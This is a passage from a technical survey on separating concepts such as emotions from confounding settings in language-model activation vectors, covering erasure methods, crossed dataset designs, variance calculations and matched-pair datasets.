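LEACE, a later method, addresses part of the criticism because it needs no trained probe and removes far less. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT, 20 rounds of null-space projection deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of it behind, while LEACE deleted only 17. But when setting and label are correlated, LEACE still removes a direction partly aligned with the labelled concept.

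Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) reply more directly in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. Their method trains probes for the confound and the concept together, and requires the two directions to be at right angles. It deletes a direction only if that direction predicts the confound better than it predicts the concept. They repeated the clean-classifier test on the contradiction task, with two exclamation marks after the second sentence as the confound. Their method did not reduce accuracy, while the others, including LEACE, reduced it more as the correlation grew.

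In another test, they used classifiers trained on correlated data. On text, the new method did only about as well as LEACE. They suspect that training had made the two directions in BERT overlap. On images, the new method did better than the others but still lost accuracy when the correlation was strong.

For checking any removal method, Kumar and colleagues propose a score based on the exceptions:

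ψ = |1 − A / A*|

A is the repaired classifier's accuracy on texts that break the usual pairing of setting and emotion, such as joyful hospital stories, and A* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same texts. A researcher could estimate A* by training a fear classifier on stories from a single setting. If the clean classifier is right on 90% of these texts and the repaired one on 63%, ψ is 0.3. Ideally, ψ is near 0.

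### Using neutral texts

Sofroniew and colleagues had no labels for the scenes in their emotion stories, but noticed that things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced their vectors. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed the principal components of the activations. They kept the largest ones, u₁ to uₘ, until these explained 50% of the variance, and projected them all out of each emotion vector:

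v′ = v − Σ (uⱼ · v) uⱼ

This made scores fluctuate less from one token to the next but did not change the main findings. The original vectors may have contained few serious confounds, or the neutral transcripts may have lacked the ones that mattered.

The method can only find settings that vary among the neutral texts. If half of these texts took place in hospitals and half at weddings, the hospital axis would account for 2.5 of the 2.75 units of variance in the example, so it would be the first component, and projecting it out would correct the vector exactly. If they all took place in offices, no component would point towards hospitals, and the projection would not fix the vector.

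Neutral texts are especially likely to lack the scenes most closely tied to an emotion. A story about a man who can't pay his rent would probably not count as neutral, so money trouble could easily remain in a vector for desperation. The largest components may also include something that belongs to the emotion, such as how personal a text is, and the 50% threshold does not prevent this.

### Using other concepts

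Texts about other concepts can take the place of neutral ones. Xenos and colleagues developed a filter that keeps the directions in which the target concept's texts vary and the other concepts' texts do not:

1. Average the activations for each concept, then average these averages to get a common centre, m.
2. Compute the target's displacement, δ = (target's average) − m. This is the unfiltered vector.
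3. For each concept c, compute a matrix S_c, the average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ over its texts. It records how far the texts lie from the centre in every direction.
4. Compute A = S_target − r × (average S_c of the other concepts). The number r sets how heavily to penalise variation found in the other concepts.
5. Find the k directions in which A is largest (its leading eigenvectors) and project δ onto them.

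Suppose the collection contains many other emotions, all split evenly between hospitals and weddings, while 90% of the fear texts are still set in hospitals. The unfiltered vector is (1, 1.2), with a cosine of 0.64 to the fear axis. Keeping one direction raises the cosine to 0.83 with r = 1 and to 0.98 with r = 3, because the other emotions vary a lot along the hospital axis and the filter therefore treats it as shared. If the other emotions occurred only at weddings, the hospital axis would appear specific to fear, and the cosine would be 0.32 for any r.

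Xenos and colleagues also tried the filter in the planted-topic experiment described at the beginning. The table compares the filtered vector with the earlier results.

| Vector | Topic mix | Cosine with planted topic | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Natural | – | 0.565 |
| Unfiltered | Skewed | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| Filtered | Skewed | 0.071 | 0.543 |
| Known topic direction deleted | Skewed | 0 | 0.583 |

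The filter recovered most of the loss without any topic labels, and the drop in cosine suggests it did so by removing the topic. This is the best evidence that a repair can work when nobody has labelled the confound. But Xenos and colleagues formed the topic groups by clustering activations, so the topics were guaranteed to be easy to detect in the activations. A recurring scene that affects the activations less might be harder to filter out.

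The filter also improved steering on ordinary data, though not necessarily by removing confounds. Xenos and colleagues tuned k and r separately for seven emotions in each of three models, and in five of the 21 cases tuning set r to 0. With r = 0, the filter does not use the variation in the other emotions and keeps only the target's own main directions, so any improvement in those cases must have a cause other than removing confounds.

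Adding more concepts for comparison does not always help. On 20 concepts from AxBench, adding five to ten others gave most of the benefit, and the score peaked with 20 others and fell with 50. The settings these other concepts cover probably matter more than their number.

### Overlapping directions

In these examples the hospital's effect has been at a right angle to fear's. Suppose again that a hospital adds (1, 3), because reading about hospitals is slightly frightening. Projecting out the hospital direction then changes even the correct fear vector, from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.3). Like the Fisher direction in the earlier example, the new vector is better for reading fear but worse for steering.

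The loss can be much larger. Projecting one direction out of another leaves √(1 − cosine²) of its length, which is only 56% to 76% for Klein's overlapping directions for good service and good food. A researcher cannot tell from the geometry whether the deleted part belonged to the concept or to the confound. If hospitals frighten readers, the overlap between the hospital and fear directions is part of fear, and deleting it removes some of the concept. Holstege and colleagues (2023) required the two directions to be at right angles, which settles the question by assumption.

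### When every label has its own setting

If all the fear texts take place in hospitals and all the joy texts at weddings, the methods that use setting labels fail. The hospital average equals the fear average, so subtracting one from the other leaves nothing. The setting direction is the same as the concept vector, (1, 3), so projecting it out also leaves nothing. Erasing within labels is impossible because no label has two settings to compare. The theorem behind SPLICE excludes this case because no edit can both remove and preserve the same direction.

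No method, linear or not, can separate the effect of fear from the effect of hospitals using these texts, because the data would be the same whether fear caused all, part or none of the difference. Each fear text has both effects and each joy text has neither, so adding a vector d to the effect of fear and subtracting it from the effect of hospitals leaves every activation unchanged. More texts of the same kind would not help, and the same problem arises with twelve emotions if each has its own setting.

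Separating the two effects requires outside information, such as calm stories set in hospitals and calm stories set at weddings. The difference between their averages estimates the hospital's effect, (0, 3), and subtracting this from (1, 3) leaves (1, 0). Subtraction is better than projection here because it gives the right answer even if the two directions overlap. It assumes that a hospital setting changes frightening stories as much as calm ones, and checking this would require frightening stories set outside hospitals.

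## Crossing labels with settings, and how many settings are needed

A researcher who plans a dataset in advance can include calm hospital stories and frightening wedding stories, instead of adding them after a fear vector turns out to respond to hospitals. In a crossed design, every label appears equally often in every setting, so the setting effects cancel when the researcher subtracts one label's average from another's. The precision of the result depends mainly on the number of settings, and much less on the number of texts in each.

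### Filling the grid

Suppose the researcher wants vectors for six emotions and can afford 300 stories for each. The steps are:

1. List settings in which a character could plausibly feel any of the six emotions, such as a railway station, a school kitchen or a hospital waiting room.
2. Give every combination of emotion and setting (a cell) the same number of stories. With 100 settings, that means three stories in each of 600 cells.
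3. Ask readers who don't know the intended emotion to check each story. Replace a rejected story with another for the same cell, because awkward cells will probably have the most rejections and would otherwise end up short.
4. Record the setting of each finished story, along with its length, its writer and anything else that might vary with the emotion.
5. Assign whole settings to training, development or test before training any probe. Keep near-twins, such as ambulances and emergency rooms, in the same group.

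The TOEFL11 essays came close to such a grid, the emotion stories on 100 shared topics filled one exactly, and AIPsy-Affect also has one. But a grid balances only the property that defines its columns, so the researcher should record the setting from the finished text and not from the instructions. In the emotion stories, for example, the topic of a ring in a pawn shop was the same for every emotion, but the desperate man was there because he couldn't pay his rent.

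### Cells that are hard to fill

Joy at a funeral is rare. A model asked to write about it may produce something bizarre, or a mourner smiling through tears, which is mostly grief. The simplest fix is to drop funerals for all six emotions, which keeps every remaining setting paired with every emotion. Describing the setting more broadly, as a large family gathering, is riskier because the model will probably choose funerals for grief and birthdays for joy, which would confound setting with emotion again.

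A single empty cell biases a contrast only slightly. If a grid has 20 settings and only joy lacks funerals, the fear-minus-joy vector contains a twentieth of the funeral's effect. But empty cells tend to have something in common. If joy is missing from four grim settings, the vector contains a fifth of whatever those four share. The researcher can prevent this by computing each contrast only from settings that have both labels. Fear minus joy then uses 16 settings, while fear minus grief still uses all 20.

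Another option is to fill the cell by rewriting texts that do exist. Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, did this with questions that patients had typed into a Czech cancer centre's website. They wanted a quick way to flag risky questions for an AI assistant, and worked with oncologists to define three scales, each with grades from 0 to 2:

- Medical urgency runs from a plain cough to a swollen face and trouble breathing.
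- Psychological urgency runs from no distress to suicidal intent.
- Topic sensitivity runs from finding the right department to telling one's children about the diagnosis.

A probe trained on the raw questions could have learned topics instead of grades, since a question about liver metastases differs from one about parking on every scale. Řeháček and colleagues therefore sorted 79,658 questions into topic clusters and used pairs within a topic. For each pair, a language model rewrote a low-grade question as a high-grade one, keeping its topic, length and style. A different model, which did not know the intended grade, confirmed 94% of the rewrites for medical urgency and 90% for psychological urgency, and the researchers discarded the rest. The concept vector was the average difference between the paired questions' embeddings (lists of numbers that a separate model produces for whole texts).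 The researchers put each topic cluster entirely into the training, development or test set.

They had little choice but to rewrite. Among 10,128 questions that a language model had picked from the logs as worth grading, only 28 involved medical emergencies and two expressed suicidal intent, and they kept all 30 for testing.

The probes' agreement with the oncologists' grades on real questions was 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two oncologists was 0.78 and 0.96, respectively. The probes' scores are somewhat inflated because Řeháček and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best of 13 combinations of embedding model and instruction.

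Rewriting also created a new confound. Every high-urgency question in training came from a language model, while the low-urgency questions came from patients, so a probe could have learned to recognise generated text. Two results suggest that this was not the main factor. The medical probe did about as well on real questions (0.65) as on generated ones (0.63). Changing a question's urgency grade also moved the medical score 3.7 times as much as a paraphrase that kept the grade the same, and the psychological score 6.2 times as much. Rewriting the low-urgency questions too, without changing their grade, would have removed the confound more directly.

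Topic sensitivity could not be crossed with topic, because it grades the subject matter itself. A question about parking cannot be made highly sensitive and still be about parking. This scale had no matched pairs, and 82% of the high-grade questions were compared with the average of all low-grade questions, whatever their topic. Topic accounted for 81% of the variation in the resulting score, compared with 12% of the variation in the medical urgency score and 22% in the psychological urgency score. Agreement with the oncologists was only 0.49. Řeháček and colleagues attribute these results to the missing pairs and leave open whether a direction for sensitivity exists. However, when a label is partly a judgement about the setting, a researcher has to decide what would be left of the concept if the setting were held constant.

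### Why more texts do not replace more settings

Ten thousand stories set in three hospitals provide very little information about stories set in railway stations. To quantify this, suppose a text's score is the sum of four parts: the average for its label, an amount for its setting, an amount for the particular combination of label and setting, and noise specific to the text. The last three have variances σₛ², σᵢ² and σₑ². (In the earlier formula, only fear had an interaction with the setting. Here each label has its own, so that the two labels are treated alike.) Each label has K settings, with n texts in each.

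If the two labels have separate settings, the variance of the difference between their averages is

2 × [(σₛ² + σᵢ²) / K + σₑ² / (K × n)]

If they share the same settings, it is

2 × [σᵢ² / K + σₑ² / (K × n)]

The 2 appears because both averages contribute error. With shared settings, each setting's own amount is in both averages and cancels in the subtraction, which removes σₛ². These formulas simplify the ones that *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives for psychological experiments.

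Suppose the variance is 4 for settings, 0.25 for the interaction and 1 for text noise, and that fear raises the score by 1 on average. The table gives the standard error for 300 texts per label.

| | 3 settings of 100 texts | 100 settings of 3 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate settings | 1.69 | 0.30 |
| Shared settings | 0.42 | 0.11 |

With three separate settings, the typical error is larger than the effect of fear. Increasing the number of texts per setting, n, from 100 to 10,000 only lowers the standard error from 1.685 to 1.683, because n appears only in the noise term, which was already tiny. Sharing the three settings across labels reduces the error to a quarter, and spreading the same 300 texts over 100 shared settings reduces it to a quarter of that.

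The formula also gives the number of settings needed for a chosen standard error. For shared settings,

K = 2 × (σᵢ² + σₑ² / n) / (standard error)²

For separate settings, σₛ² is added inside the brackets. With the same variances, a standard error of 0.2 requires:

| Texts per setting, for each label | Shared settings | Texts per label | Separate settings per label | Texts per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
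| 1 | 63 | 63 | 263 | 263 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 230 | 690 |
| 10 | 18 | 180 | 218 | 2,180 |
| 100 | 13 | 1,300 | 213 | 21,300 |

Twelve shared settings can't reach 0.2, no matter how many texts each contains. Using one text per cell requires the fewest texts overall, but then the interaction can't be separated from the noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks scored by language models, repeats every measurement three times for a similar reason. Two to five texts per cell is probably a sensible compromise, since adding a new setting usually takes more effort than writing another story in an existing one.

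These variances are invented, and a real project must estimate them from a pilot. With shared settings, the researcher only has to compute the difference between fear and joy within each setting, then divide the standard deviation of those differences by √K to get the standard error. But an estimate from very few settings is unreliable. With three shared settings, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors either way, or 1.8 points here, so even a true effect of 1 would probably go undetected. With 100 settings, it extends 0.21 points. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating results from fewer than about five independent groups as descriptive only. Its example compares language models, but the same statistics apply to settings.

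The 0.30 for separate settings is also a best case, because the formula assumes that settings were assigned to labels at random. Judd and colleagues warn that non-random assignment generally biases the comparison. If the fear stories are set in hospitals, on cliffs and in dark woods because those places are frightening, even a hundred such settings will have that in common, and that part of the error will not shrink as K grows. Judd and colleagues advise crossing whenever possible. One of their examples is an experiment on how people judge faces by race. Photographs of different people give each race its own set of faces, but using a computer to make a version of every face for each race lets both conditions share the same faces.

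Choosing settings that resemble one another lowers the variances, but the results may not apply to other settings. Judd and colleagues describe this problem in face research, where experimenters often edit out beards and other distinctive features. This makes the results more precise but limits them to faces edited in the same way. Similarly, a fear vector built from texts set in 100 kinds of waiting room would have a small standard error but might fail on texts set in a forest.

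### From word lists to language models

Psychologists worked through the same problem with words. Suppose people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. Testing another 500 people can establish with high certainty that people recognise these nouns faster than these verbs, but a claim about nouns and verbs in general also depends on the sample of words, which is still only 20 of each. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), Clark criticised psychologists for treating their word lists as if they were the whole language instead of a sample from it. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) trace the criticism to Coleman (1964).

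In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no true effect and found that, in extreme cases, the usual tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) wrote in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that the criticism had profoundly changed how researchers analysed studies of language and memory. Baayen and colleagues argued for statistical models that treat both people and words as samples, and psychologists later extended the idea to faces and therapists.

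Even so, researchers have kept enlarging only one sample. Judd and colleagues cite a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge. They show that adding participants to such a study raises its chance of detecting a real effect only up to a limit, which can be well below 100%.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's argument to testing language models, and Noël applies it to probes. Noël's 36 pairs of framings, described earlier, were meant to show whether a model detects that it is being tested. A direction computed from a single task inside these framings had a cosine similarity of 0.9925 to the direction from the full set, so adding tasks could not improve it much.

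Noël then measured how reliably these scores rank different models, using a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. With one pair of framings it was 0.018. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of framings would raise it to 0.541. If models differ as much as published scores imply, reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take about nine pairs of framings. Using the variances measured in a second family of models, it would take ten. Treating the "testing" and "ordinary use" halves of each pair as separate samples raises the requirement to 56 testing framings. The main analysis covers only four models, so none of these numbers is a safe rule for other work. The finding that adding framings improves reliability more than adding tasks is much better established, because it also appeared in two further families.

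A crossed design can also show when a nuisance affects the results more than the concept does. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 small language models. They crossed five personas with five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the symbols for the answers. For a substantial share of the questions, differences between the equivalent versions accounted for more than half of the variation that the design could explain.

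Extra settings may improve a probe as well as the estimate of a difference. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trained probes on robot-control models to read how far a robot had got with its task. On tasks absent from training, the best probe trained on one task explained about 39% of the variation in progress. This rose to 71% with two training tasks and about 85% with eight, then levelled off. These figures are for the best combinations of tasks rather than typical ones, and the choice of tasks still made a large difference. Each added task also brought 500 more recordings, so the gain does not come purely from variety. Eight settings may well be too few for emotional stories, whose settings vary in more ways than ten robot tasks do.

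### Drawing the surroundings at natural rates

The researcher in the example chose the settings by hand and gave them equal shares. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, instead tried to make the surroundings of a concept as ordinary as possible. The concepts were elements of the Python programming language, such as the "for" loop, which repeats an instruction. Wilam wanted to find which of the 147,456 neurons (internal units) of the model OpenCoder-1.5B respond to each element. The method has so far been tested only on computer code, not on anything as loosely defined as a setting in a story.

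For the "for" loop, the procedure was roughly this:

1. List everything around a loop that can vary: the names and values in it, how deeply it sits inside other code, which other elements stand nearby, and the length of the text.
2. Measure how common each possibility is in 253,398 public Python files.
3. Generate 720 programs that contain a loop, drawing the surroundings at those rates and logging every choice.
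4. Generate 720 more in which the word "for" appears without being a loop, for instance in a comment, with a similar mix of surroundings.
5. Subtract each neuron's average response to the programs without a loop from its average response to those with one, measured in units of the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code.
6. Generate everything again with new surroundings and repeat the calculation. The distance between the two results serves as the unit of noise.

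Wilam spread the programs with a loop evenly over three positions in the code and three amounts of surrounding text, but drew names and neighbouring elements at the rates found in the public files. The programs without a loop could not fill all nine combinations of position and amount equally, because some uses of the word do not fit in every one.

The two draws agreed closely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986 over 188 elements, but this made the results look more certain than they were because both draws used the same eight basic forms of each element. Each set of 720 programs placed those eight forms in 90 surroundings each. A comparable set of emotion stories would retell eight plots in 90 places, and adding new places would not reveal the effect of a ninth plot. Wilam therefore calculated the margins of error by resampling the eight forms, and suggests using more forms with fewer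 programs each. Typically, 56 of the 720 programs were enough to give almost the same result as all of them, so most of the other 664 could have been used for new forms with little loss of accuracy.

The programs also contained a confound that the design was supposed to prevent. For eight elements, some neighbouring code appeared at different rates in programs with and without the element. The largest gap for each element ranged from 19 to 68 percentage points, although the plan allowed at most 15. For one of them, the "with" statement, correcting the difference moved the result by 5.5 units of noise. Wilam found the mismatch by counting neighbours in the text of the finished programs. A researcher could count recurring details, such as unpaid rent, in finished stories in the same way.

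### Equal cells or natural frequencies

Natural frequencies make a dataset resemble the texts on which someone will use a vector, while equal numbers of texts in each combination of setting and emotion make it easier to attribute a difference to the concept. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because "natural frequencies" can mean how common each setting is or how common each emotion is within a setting. Only the second creates the confound, as shown earlier for averages.

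A researcher with a full grid can therefore choose the weights afterwards:

v = Σ wₖ × (average fear text in setting k − average joy text in setting k)

Here the weights wₖ add up to 1. Equal weights count every setting the same, and natural weights match how often each setting occurs in real use. Both remove the setting's own effect, but they can give different vectors if fear affects the activations differently across settings. The weights mattered in Wilam's data, where reweighting the surroundings moved the typical result by 2.34 units of noise, and the result moved by less than one unit for only four of the 188 elements.

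Natural weights also give a less precise estimate. If five of the 100 settings in the earlier calculation make up 60% of real use and the other 95 share the rest equally, the standard error rises from 0.11 to 0.29, about the same as with 14 equally weighted settings. Equal weights are the better default for a vector meant to represent fear in general, or to steer a model towards it in any story. No list of settings is neutral, though, because a researcher who includes four kinds of hospital gives hospitals four times the weight of a setting listed once.

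Anyone who wants to use a probe as an alarm also needs to test it on data where the labels occur at their natural frequencies. The medical probe built by Řeháček and colleagues missed none of the 28 emergencies, but it graded 19.5% of 133 harmless questions too high. In a test with equally many emergencies and harmless questions, it would raise about one needless alert for every five emergencies. About one in 360 of the graded questions from the logs was an emergency. If most of the others were harmless, the same probe would raise about 70 needless alerts for each emergency, and a hospital would need to know that before choosing a threshold.

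A natural test can't replace the balanced one, because a probe can score higher on it by using the setting, as in the invented hospital collection. Researchers who want to detect fear itself should choose between probes on the balanced grid, with whole settings held out, and then use natural text to set the chosen probe's threshold and count its false alarms.

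## Matched texts that differ only in the concept

A grid of settings and emotions balances only the properties a researcher has listed. Two stories set in the same railway station can still have different characters, events and weather, and any of these may vary with the emotion. A matched pair keeps these constant too. Its two texts share setting, characters and form, but only one contains the target concept.

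### What the subtraction removes

Take two texts in setting k, one fearful and one calm. In the earlier notation, the difference between their activations is

h₊ − h₋ = c + iₖ + (ε₊ − ε₋)

Both texts in a pair contain the setting effect sₖ, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the settings no longer have to be equally common. Even if nine pairs in ten take place in hospitals, subtracting the calm patient (0, 3) from the frightened patient (1, 3) gives (1, 0), and subtracting a calm groom from a frightened groom gives the same result. The interaction iₖ does not cancel, so the pairs still need to cover many settings.

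Pairing also reduces noise, because the two versions share most of their sentences. If each text's noise has variance σ² and the noise in the two versions has correlation ρ, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, this is a fifth of the variance for two unrelated texts, so 40 pairs estimate the mean difference about as precisely as 200 unmatched texts per label.

Scene details that appear in both versions cancel in the same way, but details that the editing changed do not:

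average difference = c + average iₖ + Σ (aⱼ − bⱼ) dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the effect of detail j, aⱼ is the share of texts with the concept that contain it, and bⱼ is the share of texts without the concept that do. Random changes, such as a different first name, average out over many pairs, but changes that keep occurring on the same side of the pairs remain however many pairs there are.

Both texts in a pair should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a probe that has memorised a training story will tend to give the other text in the pair the same label, which is always wrong, and the test score will be too low.

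### The same scene without the stakes

In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) made pairs of texts by removing whatever makes a scene emotional. The dataset has 192 short vignettes, four for each combination of eight emotions and six domains. The emotions are rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. The domains are broad situations such as financial betrayal, medical failure and caring for someone. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the vignettes without using any word for the target emotion. Each has a neutral version with the same characters, objects and place, a similar sentence structure and about the same length.

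In one rage vignette, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund and sees "Zero balance. His brother's signature on the withdrawal form". In the neutral version, the corresponding line is "The balance had grown by four percent over the quarter." The two texts have 82 and 81 words.

| | Rage version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| The papers | On the floor, where the father threw them | On the table, where he sorted them |
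| The brother | Made six withdrawals, each just too small to be reported | Co-signed the account, which received six automatic deposits |
| The week of the latest one | The brother urged him to save more | The two met for dinner |
| The phone | He picks it up, puts it down and picks it up again | He checks the account and returns to his spreadsheet |

A score for family finances could not distinguish these texts, but a score for theft, losing money or thrown papers could. Keeman describes the remaining difference as "betrayal versus routine", which is accurate but covers more than rage. Some of that difference is part of rage itself, since anger usually involves a perceived wrong, much as fear involves perceived danger. But a betrayal can also cause grief, or go unnoticed. To separate anger from betrayal, a researcher would need versions of the scene that the dataset doesn't include, such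 as one in which the father finds the withdrawals and mostly worries about his brother.

Each pair also compares an emotional scene with an unemotional one, so the average difference for rage contains whatever all eight emotions have in common. This common part is easy to detect. In the earlier set of 96 vignettes and 96 neutral versions, Keeman found that probes separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly in all six models, within the first 9 to 38% of the layers. A vector for rage in particular should therefore leave the common part out:

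v = (rage − neutral) − average over all eight emotions of (emotion − neutral)

This removes general signs of trouble or importance. It does not remove betrayal if the rage vignettes contain more of it than the others.

### Checks on the wording

Keeman used three programs to check the vignettes for emotion words. The first used a list that links about 14,000 English words to emotions. Words on the list appeared at a slightly lower rate in the emotional versions (0.060) than in the neutral ones (0.071).

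The second program was a neural network trained to sort Reddit comments into seven emotion classes. It named the right emotion for 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of ordinary texts that contained emotion words. Random guessing would score 14.3%. The score is so low because the network labelled most of the vignettes as disgust. This is good evidence that the network depends on emotion words, but weak evidence that the vignettes' emotions are hard to recognise. Probes on the earlier set identified the emotions very well, and Keeman reports no ratings that would show whether human readers can recognise them.

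The third program scores sentiment from a list of positive and negative words. Its results suggest that the two versions differ in vocabulary even without emotion words. Keeman's rank statistics correspond to an AUROC of 0.69 for separating emotional from neutral versions by this score, only slightly below the 0.73 for the neural network's estimate of how emotional each text is. The share of negative words was about three times as large in the emotional versions as in the neutral ones. None of the strongly positive or negative words named an emotion, but they included "death", "died" and "wrong". A probe that separates the pairs therefore can't be relying on emotion words, but it could be relying on words for bad events.

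Emotional scenes may also be more vivid than routine ones. To test whether a probe is detecting vividness, the dataset includes 48 detailed but unemotional texts, about subjects such as a lathe cutting brass or a ship sailing along a coast. If the probe scores them as highly as the emotional vignettes, it is detecting vividness. In the earlier work, Keeman tried 24 such texts on a probe for emotional content. The probe gave them an average probability of 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes, so vividness doesn't explain its success. But the 48 newer texts contain no human stakes, relationships or moral questions, so a probe for people in trouble would pass this test as easily as a probe for emotion. Vivid scenes of calm people in serious situations, such as a surgeon repairing an artery, would be a harder test.

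### Three domains or six

Keeman argues that six domains can separate emotion from domain where three or fewer could not. In Keeman's example, a feature of the activations that responds to financial betrayal regardless of the emotion would look like an emotion feature in a dataset with three domains, but like a domain feature in one with six.

Two domains are enough to separate emotion from topic if every emotion appears in both, but even sixty are too few if each emotion has its own domains. Suppose the feature scores 1 on every text about financial betrayal and 0 on all others, and every emotion appears equally often in every domain. Each emotion then has an average score of 1/3 with three domains and 1/6 with six. In both cases, the domain accounts for all the variation in the scores and the emotion for none. In the earlier paper, Keeman described the three-domain set as controlling for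 topic.

More domains do help in other ways. The neutral version of a rage story about betrayal contains no betrayal, so a feature for betrayal separates the two versions just as a feature for rage would. This happens in a third of the rage pairs with three domains and in a sixth with six. More domains also make estimates more precise and let a researcher train a probe on five domains and test it on the sixth.

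However, the number of emotional vignettes has only doubled, while Keeman's earlier test of emotion against topic needed it to triple.

The six domains balance the general situation across emotions, but the events within it still vary with the emotion, as they do in the stories about the pawned ring. Within financial betrayal, rage comes from a theft by a trusted person, grief from a lost inheritance, and terror from a threat to a child's future. For the positive emotions, the outcome is reversed.

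### Two texts from one template

Keeman wrote a few hundred texts with great care. Abdelwahab and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, automated the work and produced between 8,296 and 15,350 texts for each of four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Their procedure was:

1. Take one to three consecutive sentences from an old book as a template. A language model removes templates that are incoherent or not about people, which left 30,000.
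2. Give a language model, GPT-4o, the template and a definition of the concept. One instance writes a new text that follows the template's word order and shows the concept. Another writes a text to which the concept is irrelevant.
3. Change the required context after every five examples, rotating through workplaces, sports, politics, social media and others.
4. Have the language model label every text again, using only the definition. These labels matched people's labels on 92 to 98% of a hand-labelled sample.
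5. Keep only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, and discard pairs that name the concept or use a close synonym.

The last step gives both labels the same mix of templates, so sentence structure should help a probe very little. Abdelwahab and colleagues checked a sample by eye but did not systematically test whether the texts followed their templates.

In one template, a Miss Anstice says she wants the girls to understand something. The text with ambition is "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently. The text without it is "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty. Both are about social media and have similar grammar, but the speaker and the verb differ, and only Jake mentions a number and a deadline. The names should average out over thousands of pairs, but the numbers and deadlines may not, because ambitious people tend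 to have targets.

Other published pairs also differ in scene. The model used a template about baking bread day and night to write one text about a woman developing apps and another about a woman sorting family albums. If the texts with ambition are usually set at work and those without it at leisure, the ambition vector will also encode work. The required contexts are too broad to prevent this.

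The texts in the envy pairs may differ in sentiment as well as envy. Under the instructions, texts without the concept should not show its opposite either. Yet in four of the five printed pairs, the text without envy expresses goodwill, agreement or praise. In one, for example, a character leaves a heartfelt comment on someone's profile picture. A vector built from such pairs could represent the contrast between resentment and warmth, and an indifferent character would then score somewhere in between. Five pairs are too few to show how common this is.

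The texts differ in vocabulary. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged Llama-3-8B's initial token vectors, as Hollowell did with Gemma's, and a probe on those averages still detected ambition with 87% accuracy. Probes on the last token in later layers reached 91 to 92%.

A second test kept the setting more constant. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept, with the concept present only in the two sentences that join the paragraphs. They applied the ambition probe after every word. On average, its output rose above 0.5 in the joining sentences and fell below 0.5 in the rest. The story continues across those sentences, so its general setting can't explain the rise and fall. Recurring phrases still could, because the same language model wrote the joining sentences and was told to make the concept obvious.

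### One event that pleases one person and hurts another

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) puts two opposite feelings into the same text. In one scene, a shop posts its raffle results. Maya wins and takes the prize voucher, while Lena, the runner-up, argues with the staff. Maya is labeled with joy and Lena with anger. The dataset has 1,000 such scenes, each with one of five positive emotions and one of five negative ones.

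Such a scene is a perfect match for any score computed from the whole text. Its average activation is the same whether the question concerns Maya or Lena, so a probe that uses it must give both women the same score. To build a vector, a researcher would need activations tied to one person. One option is to follow the scene with a question about Lena's feelings, record the activation at the end, and subtract the activation for the same question about Maya. The scene is identical in both cases. Bommana and colleagues tested models' answers and not their activations, so nobody has yet shown with this dataset that such a vector would work.

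GPT-5.2 wrote the scenes, inspired by Reddit posts about personal conflicts, and avoided about seventy words and phrases that reveal emotions. Two annotators independently labelled each character's emotion and settled disagreements by discussion. The best of seven language models, GPT-5.5, had an F1 score of 67.3 out of 100, and the seven averaged 65.3. The annotators' first answers scored 93.0, although this comparison favours them because they also decided the final labels.

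Classifiers built to find one emotion per text scored much lower, between 11.8 and 29.0. The best of them had scored 79.6 on Reddit comments with the same ten emotions. A large drop is expected, because a classifier that labels the text as a whole cannot determine whose feeling to report.

For each person, the language models chose among five emotions that were all positive or all negative, matching the correct answer, so their scores don't measure how well they work out who is pleased and who is hurt. The models only had to identify the specific emotion, and the scene can help greatly with that because every emotion in the dataset has a required trigger. Embarrassment requires an audience, gratitude a helper, relief an earlier threat, and fear a threat that is still unresolved. A probe for embarrassment could therefore succeed by detecting onlookers.

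The errors fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 did best on fear, with an F1 of 89.3, and worst on joy, with 31.4, often mislabeling joy as relief. Bommana and colleagues suggest that fear is easy because its trigger is distinctive, while joy only requires that something good has happened. The annotators also agreed most on fear and least on joy.

The order of the characters may be another clue. In all three example scenes printed in the paper, the pleased person comes first. If most scenes follow this order, a probe could separate positive from negative by position alone. Adding a version of each scene with the roles reversed, so that Lena wins and Maya argues, would correct this. Separating an emotion from its trigger is harder, because it requires two people in the same position who react differently. For example, one runner-up might be angry and another relieved not to have to make a speech.

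### Traces of the rewriting

When a language model writes both versions, it may write them in recognisably different ways. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* that some edits need only a small, natural substitution, while others need longer or less fluent rewriting. If adding fear takes more rewriting than removing it, a fear vector will also partly represent awkward phrasing. The risk is greatest when only one version is a rewrite, as with the cancer-centre questions described earlier.

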